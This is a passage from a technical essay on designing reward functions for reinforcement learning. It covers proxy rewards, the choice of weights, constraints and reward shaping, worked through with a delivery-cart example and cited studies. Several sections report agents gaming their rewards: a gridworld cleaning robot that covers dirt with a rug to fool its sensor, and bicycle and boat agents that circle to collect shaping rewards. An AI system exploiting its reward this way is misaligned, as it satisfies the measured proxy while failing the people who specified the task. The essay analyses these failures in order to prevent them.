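In other harmless cases, the omitted attribute doesn't compete with the rest. Below 6 metres per second, the cart can't save time by breaking its load, so the assumption of a shared budget fails and leaving the load out of the reward does no harm. Above that speed, the cart can only go faster by breaking its load, and the theorem's mechanism applies. Raising the time weight moved the best speed from below this limit to above it. The assumption of complete optimisation can also fail. A recommendation system that stopped optimising at the third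 row of the table would still have done more good than harm.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study how often optimising a proxy turns out badly, without modelling resources. They treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error and examine how the goal changes as one selects for higher proxy values. If both goal and error follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, each extra point of proxy comes with about 0.8 extra points of the goal.

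The outcome can be very different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A very high proxy value then probably reflects a large error. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal, so selecting for the proxy drives the goal towards zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimisation stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. A designer who doesn't know what the reward omits is unlikely to know how the error is distributed.

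### Replies to the theorem

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two replies is to stop the robot from affecting any attribute the proxy omits. If the omitted attributes stay constant and the proxy correctly values the others, every gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in true reward. They admit that it is hard to hold many unlisted attributes constant.

Amodei and colleagues had already described problems with simple versions of this idea. A robot penalized for any difference from the starting state will also resist changes that people make. The penalty could instead measure the difference from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer represents the state, since a spinning fan might count as constant or as constantly changing.

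The other solution is to keep updating the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as how much the true reward rises per unit of budget spent on it. If the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the robot reduces other attributes only to increase these, small improvements in the proxy always improve the true reward. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and quality start with sensitivities of 0.5, and diversity and well-being with 0.07, so the original proxy is the right one to start with. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should switch the system off.

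This guarantee requires the designers to react faster than the robot changes the world, and the robot must not interfere with their ability to change its reward. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a negligible gain, the only safe choice is to turn it off at once. The designers also have to judge how much well-being matters at each stage, even though they left it out because it was hard to measure. Still, ranking the attributes is probably easier than writing a formula for each.

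*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) questions how much earlier work of this kind proves. It says that most known cases of reward hacking did little damage, and that it remains unclear whether the worse scenarios, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid. A designer can typically patch a failure after finding it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The paper also proves that if even a very capable agent could bring about any particular outcome with a probability of at most one in a million, a safe reward has to contain enough information to identify roughly a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

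This result assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. A feature-based reward assumes the opposite, that a penalty for speed learned in one corridor also applies in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number would stay very large. That seems plausible for their example, an agent that maintains an energy grid's software, but much less plausible for a cart whose state is two numbers.

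Their remedies are to update the reward during use, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed, and to limit the agent's capabilities, for instance by stopping training early or keeping its policy close to a known safe one. Marklund and colleagues prove that the right limit can make an agent with an imperfect reward better than no agent. For the cart, the right limit is a motor that can't exceed 6 metres per second. Urgent deliveries would then take 16.7 seconds instead of 20, and the glass would arrive unbroken. But to choose that motor, the designer would need to know the speed at which the glass breaks, or at least suspect that something in the cart might break.

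## Why the weights are hard to get right

Even if the list of features is right and some set of weights on them would rank behaviour exactly as people want, the designer still has to find those weights. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng considered this problem for highway driving. A good driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays clear of the curb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, doesn't change lanes too often and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. To write a reward function, they would have had to state exactly how to trade these off against each other. Both could drive competently, but they didn't believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well".

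The true reward may be easy to put into words but hard to compute. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a driver's might be "personal happiness", which nobody knows how to calculate from the positions and speeds of cars. They wrote that designers often tweak a reward by hand until they get the behaviour they want. From talking to engineers and from their own work with robots, they concluded that the difficulty of writing rewards by hand was a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. In 2026, Shi and Knox still described trial and error as common practice, even among experts.

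### Weights as prices

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one feature makes up for a change in the other. With weights of 1 on time and 0.04 on v², a second of delay lowers the cart's reward as much as adding 25 units to its v² total. Slowing down from 5 to 4 metres per second over 100 metres adds five seconds and removes 100 units of v², which offset only four seconds of delay, so the cart doesn't slow down. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) calls such a ratio an exchange rate. If one feature has three times the weight of another, a gain of three units of the second makes up for losing one unit of the first.

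People know roughly what an hour of their time is worth, but hardly anyone knows how heavily to penalise v². A designer can instead choose the behaviour first and work out the weights from it. For the cart to travel at 5 metres per second, the ratio of its weights has to be 25. However, this requires knowing the best speed in advance, which the learning algorithm was supposed to find.

The designer could instead ask the people affected what they would trade. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists 12 important mistakes people often make when answering such questions. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a survey about car safety devices in which people would pay only 20% more, on average, to cut their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. If someone would pay $100 for the smaller cut and $120 for the larger one, they would be paying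 $25 for each 1-in-100,000 reduction in the first case and $10 in the second. A designer would therefore get very different weights for risk from the two questions.

Even the value people put on an hour depends on how the question is asked. Baron had 53 people, mostly students, imagine buying a CD player. When he asked how much more than $90 they would pay to save an hour of travel, their answers implied about $16 an hour. When he asked how much longer they would travel to get a $110 player for $90, their answers implied about $40 an hour. For a television at three times the price, the figures were about $29 and $76. Baron attributes the effect of price to people judging a saving as a proportion of the total, although an hour of travel is the same whatever they buy.

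Asking people how important each feature is can also be unreliable. In Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), people compared the importance of salary and holidays in a job offer. The salary ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and the holidays ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so it should count twice as much, but the stated importance didn't increase. Taken literally, the answers imply that each day off is worth half as much when the range is wider. A statement such as "speed matters half as much as time" has the same problem unless the designer specifies which speeds and times to compare.

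People adjusted more when asked to compare two explicit ranges, for instance by judging that the step from 5 to 25 days off was worth a fifth of the step from $25,000 to $35,000. Baron also reports that people raised no serious objections when researchers showed them inconsistencies in their answers about health and asked them to resolve these. A patient designer can probably get usable weights for familiar things with questions like these.

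Those weights would still reflect the preferences of particular people in a particular situation. Someone waiting for a blood sample and someone waiting for a library book would want different weights for the same cart. Lizotte and colleagues make this point about medicine, where some patients care most about their symptoms and others about side effects, and no amount of trial data can determine which of them is right.

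### Units and time steps

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its feature. Suppose a colleague replaces the cart's speed sensor with one that reports kilometres per hour, and leaves w₂ at 0.04. The best speed is still √(1/0.04), or 5, but now in kilometres per hour, which is about 1.4 metres per second. The trip takes 72 seconds instead of 20. To restore the old behaviour, the colleague would have to divide the weight by 3.6², which gives about 0.0031, because the feature is the square of the speed.

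This mistake is easy to spot when a cart suddenly crawls, but harder to spot in a reward that adds metres, radians and newtons, where a term may have little influence only because its unit makes the numbers small. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* describes the same dependence between weights and measurement scales in decision analysis, where it has been hard to get right.

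The length of a time step also acts as a unit. Suppose the cart's program makes ten decisions a second and the reward function subtracts 0.1 at each step, or 1 point a second. If a faster computer allows 50 decisions a second, the same line of code subtracts 5 points a second. A one-off bonus for delivering the parcel stays the same, because the cart still earns it only once.

The effect depends on which terms the code applies per step. If it applies both the time and speed penalties at every step, both grow by the same factor and the best speed stays at 5 metres per second. But the total penalty for the trip rises from 40 points to 200, so a delivery bonus of 100 no longer offsets it. If the code converts only the speed penalty to a rate per second, the best speed rises to √(5/0.04), or about 11 metres per second. Multiplying every per-step term by the length of the step, as some robotics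 software does, prevents both problems.

### Small errors and sudden switches

Suppose the true weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.04, and the designer gets only w₂ wrong. The cart's best speed is proportional to the square root of w₁/w₂, so setting w₂ to 0.01, a quarter of its true value, doubles the speed.

| w₂ as written | Speed (m/s) | Return under the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.5 | −50 |
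| 0.08 | 3.5 | −42.4 |
| 0.04 | 5 | −40 |
| 0.02 | 7.1 | −42.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −50 |
| 0.0025 | 20 | −85 |

In the cart example, a weight that is wrong by a factor of two lowers the return by only 6%, because the return changes slowly near its maximum. But errors in weights can be much larger. Forgetting to convert between metres per second and kilometres per hour puts a weight on squared speed off by a factor of 13, and a guess at the weight for something nobody has ever valued could be even further off.

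Other weights change the best policy only when they cross a threshold. Suppose the cart can decline a job, which ends the run with a return of 0, and that it gets a bonus for each delivery. Before the bonus, the best trip has a return of −40. With a bonus of 39, delivering has a return of −1, so the best policy is to stay parked. With a bonus of 41, the return is +1, and the best policy is to set off at 5 metres per second. Raising the bonus from 41 to 400 changes nothing, so no size of bonus makes the cart deliver cautiously. A designer who tried bonuses of 10, 20 and 30 would see a parked cart each time and might mistake the problem for a motor fault.

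The threshold also changes with the other weights and the length of the corridor. The best trip over 100 metres loses 200√(w₁w₂) points, so raising the speed penalty w₂ from 0.04 to 0.05 raises the loss from 40 to 44.7 points. With a bonus of 41, this increase would stop all deliveries. Lengthening the corridor to 110 metres with w₂ still at 0.04 would also stop them, since the best trip would lose 44 points.

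A sudden switch in behaviour isn't necessarily a large loss. Let w* be the true weights and w the written ones, with π* and π the best policies under each, and let Δ = μ(π*) − μ(π) be the difference between the policies' feature totals. The loss in true reward is w*·Δ, which equals (w* − w)·Δ + w·Δ. The last term can't be positive, because π is the best policy under w. Therefore:

loss ≤ (w* − w)·Δ

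If the features are right, a small error in the weights can lose only a little reward, even if it changes the behaviour completely. If the true bonus for a delivery is 41 and the designer writes 39, the cart stays parked and loses 1 point. A large error causes a large loss. If the true bonus is 400, writing 39 loses 360 points on every job. The cart stays parked in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't show how large the loss is.

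### Regions that share a best policy

Switches like this happen because the return is a weighted sum. For a fixed policy, the return w·μ(π) is linear in each weight. Plotted against the delivery bonus, it is a flat line at 0 for staying parked and a rising line for delivering at 5 metres per second. The policy with the higher line is best, so the best policy changes only where the lines cross, from staying parked below a bonus of 40 to delivering above it.

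With several weights, a policy A is best when w·μ(A) ≥ w·μ(B) for every alternative B. Each inequality divides the space of weights in two along a flat boundary. Lizotte and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many alternatives, the weights that make each one best form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. If two sets of weights make the same policy best, so does any average of them. The cart's speed, however, can take infinitely many values, so each speed is best at only one ratio of w₁ to w₂, and the best speed changes smoothly with that ratio.

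Lizotte and colleagues mapped such regions for schizophrenia treatment. Their data came from an 18-month trial that assigned patients to antipsychotic drugs at random and let them switch if a drug didn't work or had unacceptable side effects. The state included symptom severity, which is continuous. One reward used the percentile of a patient's symptoms at the end of their time in the trial, and another used the percentile of their body mass index (BMI), because many of these drugs cause weight gain. A number δ between 0 and 1 set the balance, with 0 counting only symptoms and 1 only BMI.

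Among patients who had left their first drug because of side effects and had moderate symptoms, olanzapine was best at low values of δ, risperidone in the middle and ziprasidone at high values. Quetiapine was never best for patients who had left because of side effects, whatever the value of δ or the severity of their symptoms. For patients whose first drug hadn't worked, clozapine was best unless they cared strongly about BMI. The analysis didn't measure statistical uncertainty or correct for missing data, so it is better evidence of how the weights affect which treatment ranks best than of which drug to take.

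The researchers then added quality of life as a third reward. Once the weight on BMI was fixed, how the remaining weight was split between symptoms and quality of life usually didn't change the recommendation, probably because drugs that control symptoms also improve patients' lives. Only some ratios therefore need careful thought, but a designer can't tell which without working out the regions.

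The choice of scale can make a region easy to miss. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the BMI score by 50, the same three drugs remained best in the same order, but the regions for olanzapine and risperidone shrank to a narrow range near δ = 0. A switch between drugs at δ = 0.5 would move to 1/51, about 0.02. Someone who tried δ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on could easily miss the risperidone region.

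One proposal is to show doctors and patients the range of weights for which each treatment is best, instead of first asking for exact weights. Patients whose preferences lie near the boundary between two ranges then know that the two treatments are about equally good for them, and can decide based on cost or convenience. This seems a sensible way to handle uncertain weights when there are two or three rewards. It would be much harder for a walking robot with 14 reward terms, since the ranges would be regions in a 13-dimensional space.

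### Quadratic costs and Bryson's rule

Control engineers have a version of this problem in which almost everything else is easy. In *linear quadratic regulation*, or LQR, the system has linear equations, and the controller minimises the total over time of a quadratic cost:

q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + … + qₙxₙ² + ru²

Each x is a deviation from a target, such as an error in position, and u is the control signal, such as a motor's voltage. The q's and r are weights. Once these are set, a standard computation finds the best controller, so the engineer can concentrate on choosing the weights.

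Choosing the weights takes trial and error. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, a chapter of Friedland's textbook *Control System Design*, states that minimising a quadratic cost is "rarely the true design objective". Engineers accept it as a compromise because they often can't express the real objective in mathematics, or couldn't solve the problem if they did. The chapter calls it impractical to predict from the weights how a system will behave. It recommends computing controllers for a dozen or more combinations of weights and keeping the one whose response is closest to what the designer wants.

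Even with only three state variables, it can be hard to tell what motion a set of weights will produce. An exercise in MIT's *Eigenvalues to LQR* (2025) uses a motor-driven arm whose state variables are its angle, its rotational speed and the motor current. These are given weights of 1, 10 and 100 in all six possible orders, with the weight on the input kept at 1, and students have to match each set of weights to a graph of the resulting motion. A large weight on the angle makes the arm move fast, while a large weight on rotational speed makes it move slowly. A large weight on the current can make the arm overshoot, because it can then decelerate only slowly. The exercise describes the matching as something that "can be tricky" and allows students to use software if they need to.

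The usual starting point is *Bryson's rule*, which sets each weight to 1 divided by the square of the largest acceptable value of its variable. If a position error of up to 0.1 metres is acceptable, its weight is 1/0.1², or 100. In centimetres the weight would be 1/10², or 0.01, and the penalty for any given error would be the same. Hespanha explains in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control* that the rule scales every term so that its largest acceptable value is 1, which matters most when different units make the values differ greatly in size. He adds that the rule usually gives good results but is often only the start of trial and error.

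The rule settles the units but not how important each term is. It penalizes the largest acceptable position error and the largest acceptable voltage equally, and the designer may disagree. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) therefore have the designer choose an extra factor for each variable and another for the balance between state and control. The best controller may also exceed a "largest acceptable" value briefly if this reduces the penalty enough elsewhere, since an error of 0.2 metres for one second adds 4 points to the penalty, the same as an error of 0.1 metres for four seconds.

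The designer can apply the same scaling to the delivery cart. If the largest acceptable speed is 10 metres per second, the speed penalty becomes (v/10)² per second. With a time penalty of 1 per second, the best speed is exactly 10 metres per second, and measuring speed in kilometres per hour wouldn't change it. The scaling therefore removes the mistake with the sensor but makes the cart travel at the highest acceptable speed. To get 5 metres per second, the designer has to multiply the speed penalty by 4, and the scaling rule doesn't determine that factor.

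Designers can look for the right weights by trial and error, but the number of training runs needed rises quickly with the number of features. Trying every combination of five values for each of the 13 ratios in a 14-term reward would take about 1.2 billion runs, so designers try a few and stop when the behaviour looks right. Many different weights may have passed the same test. In the 100-metre corridor, a cart with a delivery bonus of 41 behaves exactly like one with a bonus of 400. In a 150-metre corridor, where the best trip incurs 60 points in penalties, the cart with the bonus of 41 stays parked while the other still delivers.

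## Preferences that no choice of weights can express

For some preferences, no weighted sum of the chosen features ranks behaviour the way people want, so trial and error cannot find weights that work.

### Three routes

Suppose the cart carries blood samples across a hospital and can take one of three routes. Each route has a travel time in minutes and a risk, given as the chance in 1,000 of a near miss on that trip, and the aim is to keep both low.

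| Route | Time | Risk | Total with weights 1 and 1 | Total with weights 3 and 1 | Total with weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 16 |

Neither A nor C beats B on both time and risk, since A is riskier and C is slower. Yet B never has the lowest total, whatever positive weights the designer picks. With weights w₁ on time and w₂ on risk, the totals are 2w₁ + 10w₂ for A, 7w₁ + 7w₂ for B, and 10w₁ + 2w₂ for C. The lower of A's and C's totals can't exceed their average, 6w₁ + 6w₂, which is always less than B's total.

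Someone who wants neither time nor risk above 8 prefers B, the only route within both limits. Weights can't express this preference because they let a large enough saving in time make up for any amount of risk.

One reply is that the cart could toss a coin between A and C. Its time and risk would then average 6 each, which beats B on both. If only averages matter, B is a poor choice and the weighted sum is right to reject it. But every trip would break one of the limits, since each A trip has a risk of 10 and each C trip takes 10 minutes. This objection to averaging seems stronger for time than for risk, because a patient who waits ten minutes gains nothing from someone else's two-minute wait, while a hospital may well care about its near misses per year.

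Tossing coins is also hard to defend. Szepesvári (2020) points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that it raises questions of accountability and explanation, for example in autonomous driving. After a near miss on route A, the hospital would have to explain that the riskier route was chosen by a coin toss.

The same gap appears whenever the curve of possible trade-offs bows toward outcomes that are worse on both objectives. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with one variable x between 0 and π/2. The aim is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit. If the designer adds c × sin x as a penalty, any c below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 leads to x = 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. No value of c gives the right answer, which lies between these extremes. A designer who tried many weights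 would see only the extremes and could easily conclude that nothing like route B was available.

### Restoring route B with a new feature

Another reply is that the designer can add a feature that equals 1 when either cost of a trip exceeds 8, and 0 otherwise. This would penalise A and C but not B. With equal weights on time and risk, any penalty above 2 makes B the best route. With weights of 3 and 1, the penalty has to exceed 12.

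This reply works, but the designer has to notice that the feature is missing, know that the limit is 8, and set a penalty large enough to outweigh the other features. The state also has to include the trip's elapsed time and accumulated risk, which can't be read from the cart's position and speed. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) therefore adds the running total of each cost to the state and penalises every run that exceeds a limit. With an infinite penalty, only policies that keep every run within the limits are acceptable.

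### The reward hypothesis

Route B bears on a much broader claim, Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004), which holds that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton wrote that one number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) responds to them and argues against relying on a single number. The person who wants route B has a clear goal, but it isn't a weighted combination of time and risk.

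Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis for rewards that depend on the current state and action but not on earlier history. They assumed finitely many states and described tasks in three ways. The simplest is a list of acceptable policies, which a reward captures if every policy on the list is optimal and every other policy is worse. They proved that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no such reward can capture.

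One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. The cart would face this task if it had to pass one pillar on the left and another on the right, in either order, to spread the wear on the floor. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first pillar on the left or the right, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. The acceptable policies earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. The unacceptable ones earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. Both pairs sum to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both of the unacceptable ones. This is true for any number of states, including when states are continuous. Adding the side the cart took at the first pillar to the state again solves the problem.

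Such tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the lists had no matching reward. The share of lists with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. A designer may therefore be unable to write one formula that works for two hospitals.

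In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) replied by defining goals as preferences over what happens rather than over policies. They proved that a reward exists for such preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Under the fifth, putting the same event before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them or leave it unchanged, but can't strengthen or reverse it.

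The pillar task breaks the fifth axiom because the better side at the second pillar depends on what happened at the first. The preference for route B also breaks it, because whether another minute matters depends on how many have already passed. But this preference satisfies the other four axioms, since a utility of 1 for each trip within both limits and 0 for every other trip represents it. The preference is consistent, and the difficulty is that the original state leaves out the totals that the preference depends on.

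Other goals can't be expressed as a reward because they don't rank all outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals with incomparable outcomes. A hospital has such a goal if it can't say whether a bruised visitor is better than, worse than or as bad as a late blood sample.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as a language whose meaning lies in the preferences they convey, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Other languages may express goals that ordinary rewards can't. The paper cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a given range, which is close to what the person who wants route B is asking for.

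### Stating a limit instead of a weight

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer states a limit directly. The agent maximises its return while keeping the expected total of some cost at or below a level d. A common method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, has the agent maximise

return − λ × (total cost − d)

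while the algorithm adjusts λ, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*. The algorithm tends to raise λ while the cost is over the limit and lower it when there is room to spare.

In the 100-metre corridor, the designer might subtract 1 point per second and limit the cart's v² total to 500. At λ = 0.01, the cart's best speed is 10 metres per second and its v² total is 1000, so the algorithm raises λ. At λ = 0.16, its best speed is 2.5 metres per second and its total is 250, so the algorithm lowers λ. λ stops changing at 0.04, where the cart travels at 5 metres per second and its total is exactly 500, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weight.

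Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for adjusting a multiplier, 15 reached it. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run.

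Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) went further in *Constraints as Rewards* and dropped the reward. Their task was to make a robot with six telescopic legs stand up, which involves continuous angles, positions and speeds. They required, among other things, that its body never touch the floor and that no hip joint turn faster than 2 radians per second. The multipliers then served as the weights. The robot learned to stand in simulation, and the policy also worked on the real machine. Five hand-written rewards failed in simulation, but they covered only the robot's pose and falling over, so part of the advantage may have come from the longer list of requirements.

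### Why a limit on the average misses route B

Suppose the designer asks for the shortest average time with an average risk of at most 8. The cart takes A when λ is below 1 and C when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, A and C tie at 12, while B comes to 14. The best policy is to take A on three trips out of four and C on the fourth, which averages 4 minutes and a risk of exactly 8. To get B, the designer has to apply the limits to each trip, which again requires running totals in the state.

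Even the best multiplier doesn't identify the best policy. At λ = 1, always taking A breaks the limit but still ties with the right mixture. Szepesvári shows that whenever the best policy has to randomise, many policies tie and some of them break the limits.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a passage between them. Suppose the passage has a weight of 1. If one region has the highest weight, above 1, the agent stays there forever. If both regions have weights below 1, it spends half its time in the passage, which leaves too little for the regions. If all the weights are 1, every policy earns the same reward. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent is running, so that a region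 it has neglected gains weight. In a test on a continuous square with four regions, all 100 runs met the targets. However, the targets apply to long-run averages, so the agent may still neglect a region for a while.

A limit on an average also differs more from an ordinary reward than a limit on each trip does. Bowling and colleagues show that it can break independence, one of the four standard axioms, as the three routes illustrate. Under a limit of 8 on average risk, B is better than A because A breaks the limit. If a coin flip decides between A and C, the average is (6, 6), and if it decides between B and C, the average is (8.5, 4.5). Both mixes are within the limit and the one with A is faster, so the preference reverses. No reward can reproduce that ranking, however many features the designer adds.

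### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, from October 2026, uses a penalty to stop an agent from exploiting its reward. The agent is a robot in a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin, so the states are discrete. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

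| | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count, out of 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Penalised events | 2 | 1 |

The penalty was 2 points for each covered patch and 2 points if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end. Since the second robot covered nothing, its one penalised event must be a unit of dirt that it picked up and never delivered. The discount factor of 0.95 may have contributed, because picking up dirt earns 1 point at once, while a 2-point penalty 14 or more steps away is discounted to less than 1 point.

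In this world, the gain in sensor count equals the deliveries plus the penalised events, because the robot covers, delivers or keeps each unit it deals with. With a strict cap on penalised events, deliveries could therefore fall short of that gain by no more than the cap. But the experiment had no cap and kept the multiplier at 2 instead of letting an algorithm find it. The second robot also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations and the robot went back towards its old results, so the penalty alone may not be enough.

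On a grid, a rug either covers a patch or it doesn't, but in a real room it might hide 60% of a stain, so the designer would have to decide how much counts as covering.

### What limits do not solve

A limit restricts only the behavior somebody thought to list. The cleaning robot's penalty applied to both of its tricks, covering dirt and failing to deliver it, but would not have discouraged a third.

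The designer also has to choose where to set the limit, which is often easier than choosing a weight, because a nurse may know that eight minutes is too long without knowing how much weight to give each minute. Ramirez and colleagues add that relaxing a stated limit is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning. However, under a strict limit, 7.9 minutes is fine and 8.1 is unacceptable, and few people's preferences are that sharp. Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for firm requirements and penalties for everything else. They also warn that a policy can meet a limit in training and break it in new conditions.

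Imposing several limits at once can leave an agent with little it can do. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that had to satisfy every requirement at once learned to do so but failed completely at its main task. The best results came from making success at the task a requirement too. The hospital would need a similar requirement, because a cart that never leaves its charging point meets any limit on risk.

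## Reward terms added to speed up learning

A reward can rank every policy correctly and still be nearly useless for learning, because the agent may hardly ever receive it. Suppose the delivery cart's only reward is a bonus for going through the door. At the start of training, the agent has no information about where the door is, so it moves roughly at random. A cart that started at the closed end of the 100-metre corridor and moved one metre forwards or backwards at random each second would take 10,000 seconds on average to reach the door. If every run stopped after 1,000 seconds, about three runs in a thousand would reach it, and the agent would learn nothing from the rest.

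A reinforcement learning textbook from the University of Queensland calls rewards sparse when few states and actions give any reward. A robot with ten joints has far more ways to miss its goal than a cart on a line. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards*, terms that guide learning but don't measure the desired outcome. These might reward the cart for each metre of progress or for being near the door, or reward a walking robot for keeping its body upright. The practice is common, including in research on driving.

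### Outcomes and means

People want the parcel delivered, and they care about the cart being near the door only because that leads to a delivery, so a reward term for closeness rewards a means to that end. Some designers try to avoid such terms. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, the documentation for a driving simulator, describes a deliberately simple reward that leaves out things like keeping a safe distance. An agent should learn to keep its distance anyway, because the car in front could brake at any time.

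Sutton and Barto gave similar advice in their 1998 textbook, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* quotes. They wrote that the reward should not encode knowledge about how to do a task, since an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. But without such rewards, an agent may learn very slowly or not at all.

### Waiting by the door

Suppose the designer pays the cart 1 point for each second it spends within a metre of the door and 10 points for going through, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.99 per second. Once the cart is near the door, going through at once is worth 10. Waiting there for ever is worth

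1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

The best policy is never to deliver the parcel, because waiting t seconds and then delivering it is worth 100 − 90 × 0.99ᵗ, which keeps rising with t.

The delivery bonus needed to make the cart go through the door depends on the discount factor. At 0.9 per second, waiting is worth 10, so a bonus of 11 is enough. If the designer kept that bonus but later raised the factor to 0.99 so that the agent would look further ahead, waiting would be worth 100, and the cart would stop at the door unless the bonus was raised above 100.

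Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in which an agent is rewarded for keeping a bicycle upright. The rewards for balancing can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. A designer could try to fix this by adjusting the size of each reward, but the slides describe that as tricky in practice.

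### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the goal is far away, each lap of a 20-metre circle brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. The agent was paid for the first half of the lap and lost nothing on the second. (An agent in a boat-race game later circled in much the same way, collecting rewards for targets along the course.)

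*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows the problem in a short row of states. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forwards then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the pair earns 1 point. With no discount, an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than any agent that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move away from the goal, the pair loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any reward terms.

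### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and adds the following reward to each step from a state s to the next state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the task's discount factor. The potential works like height on a hill, where the agent gains reward by climbing and loses it on the way down. According to the theorem, adding this reward does not change the set of optimal policies.

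To see why, add up the extra rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every other potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way, so the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the run starts, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

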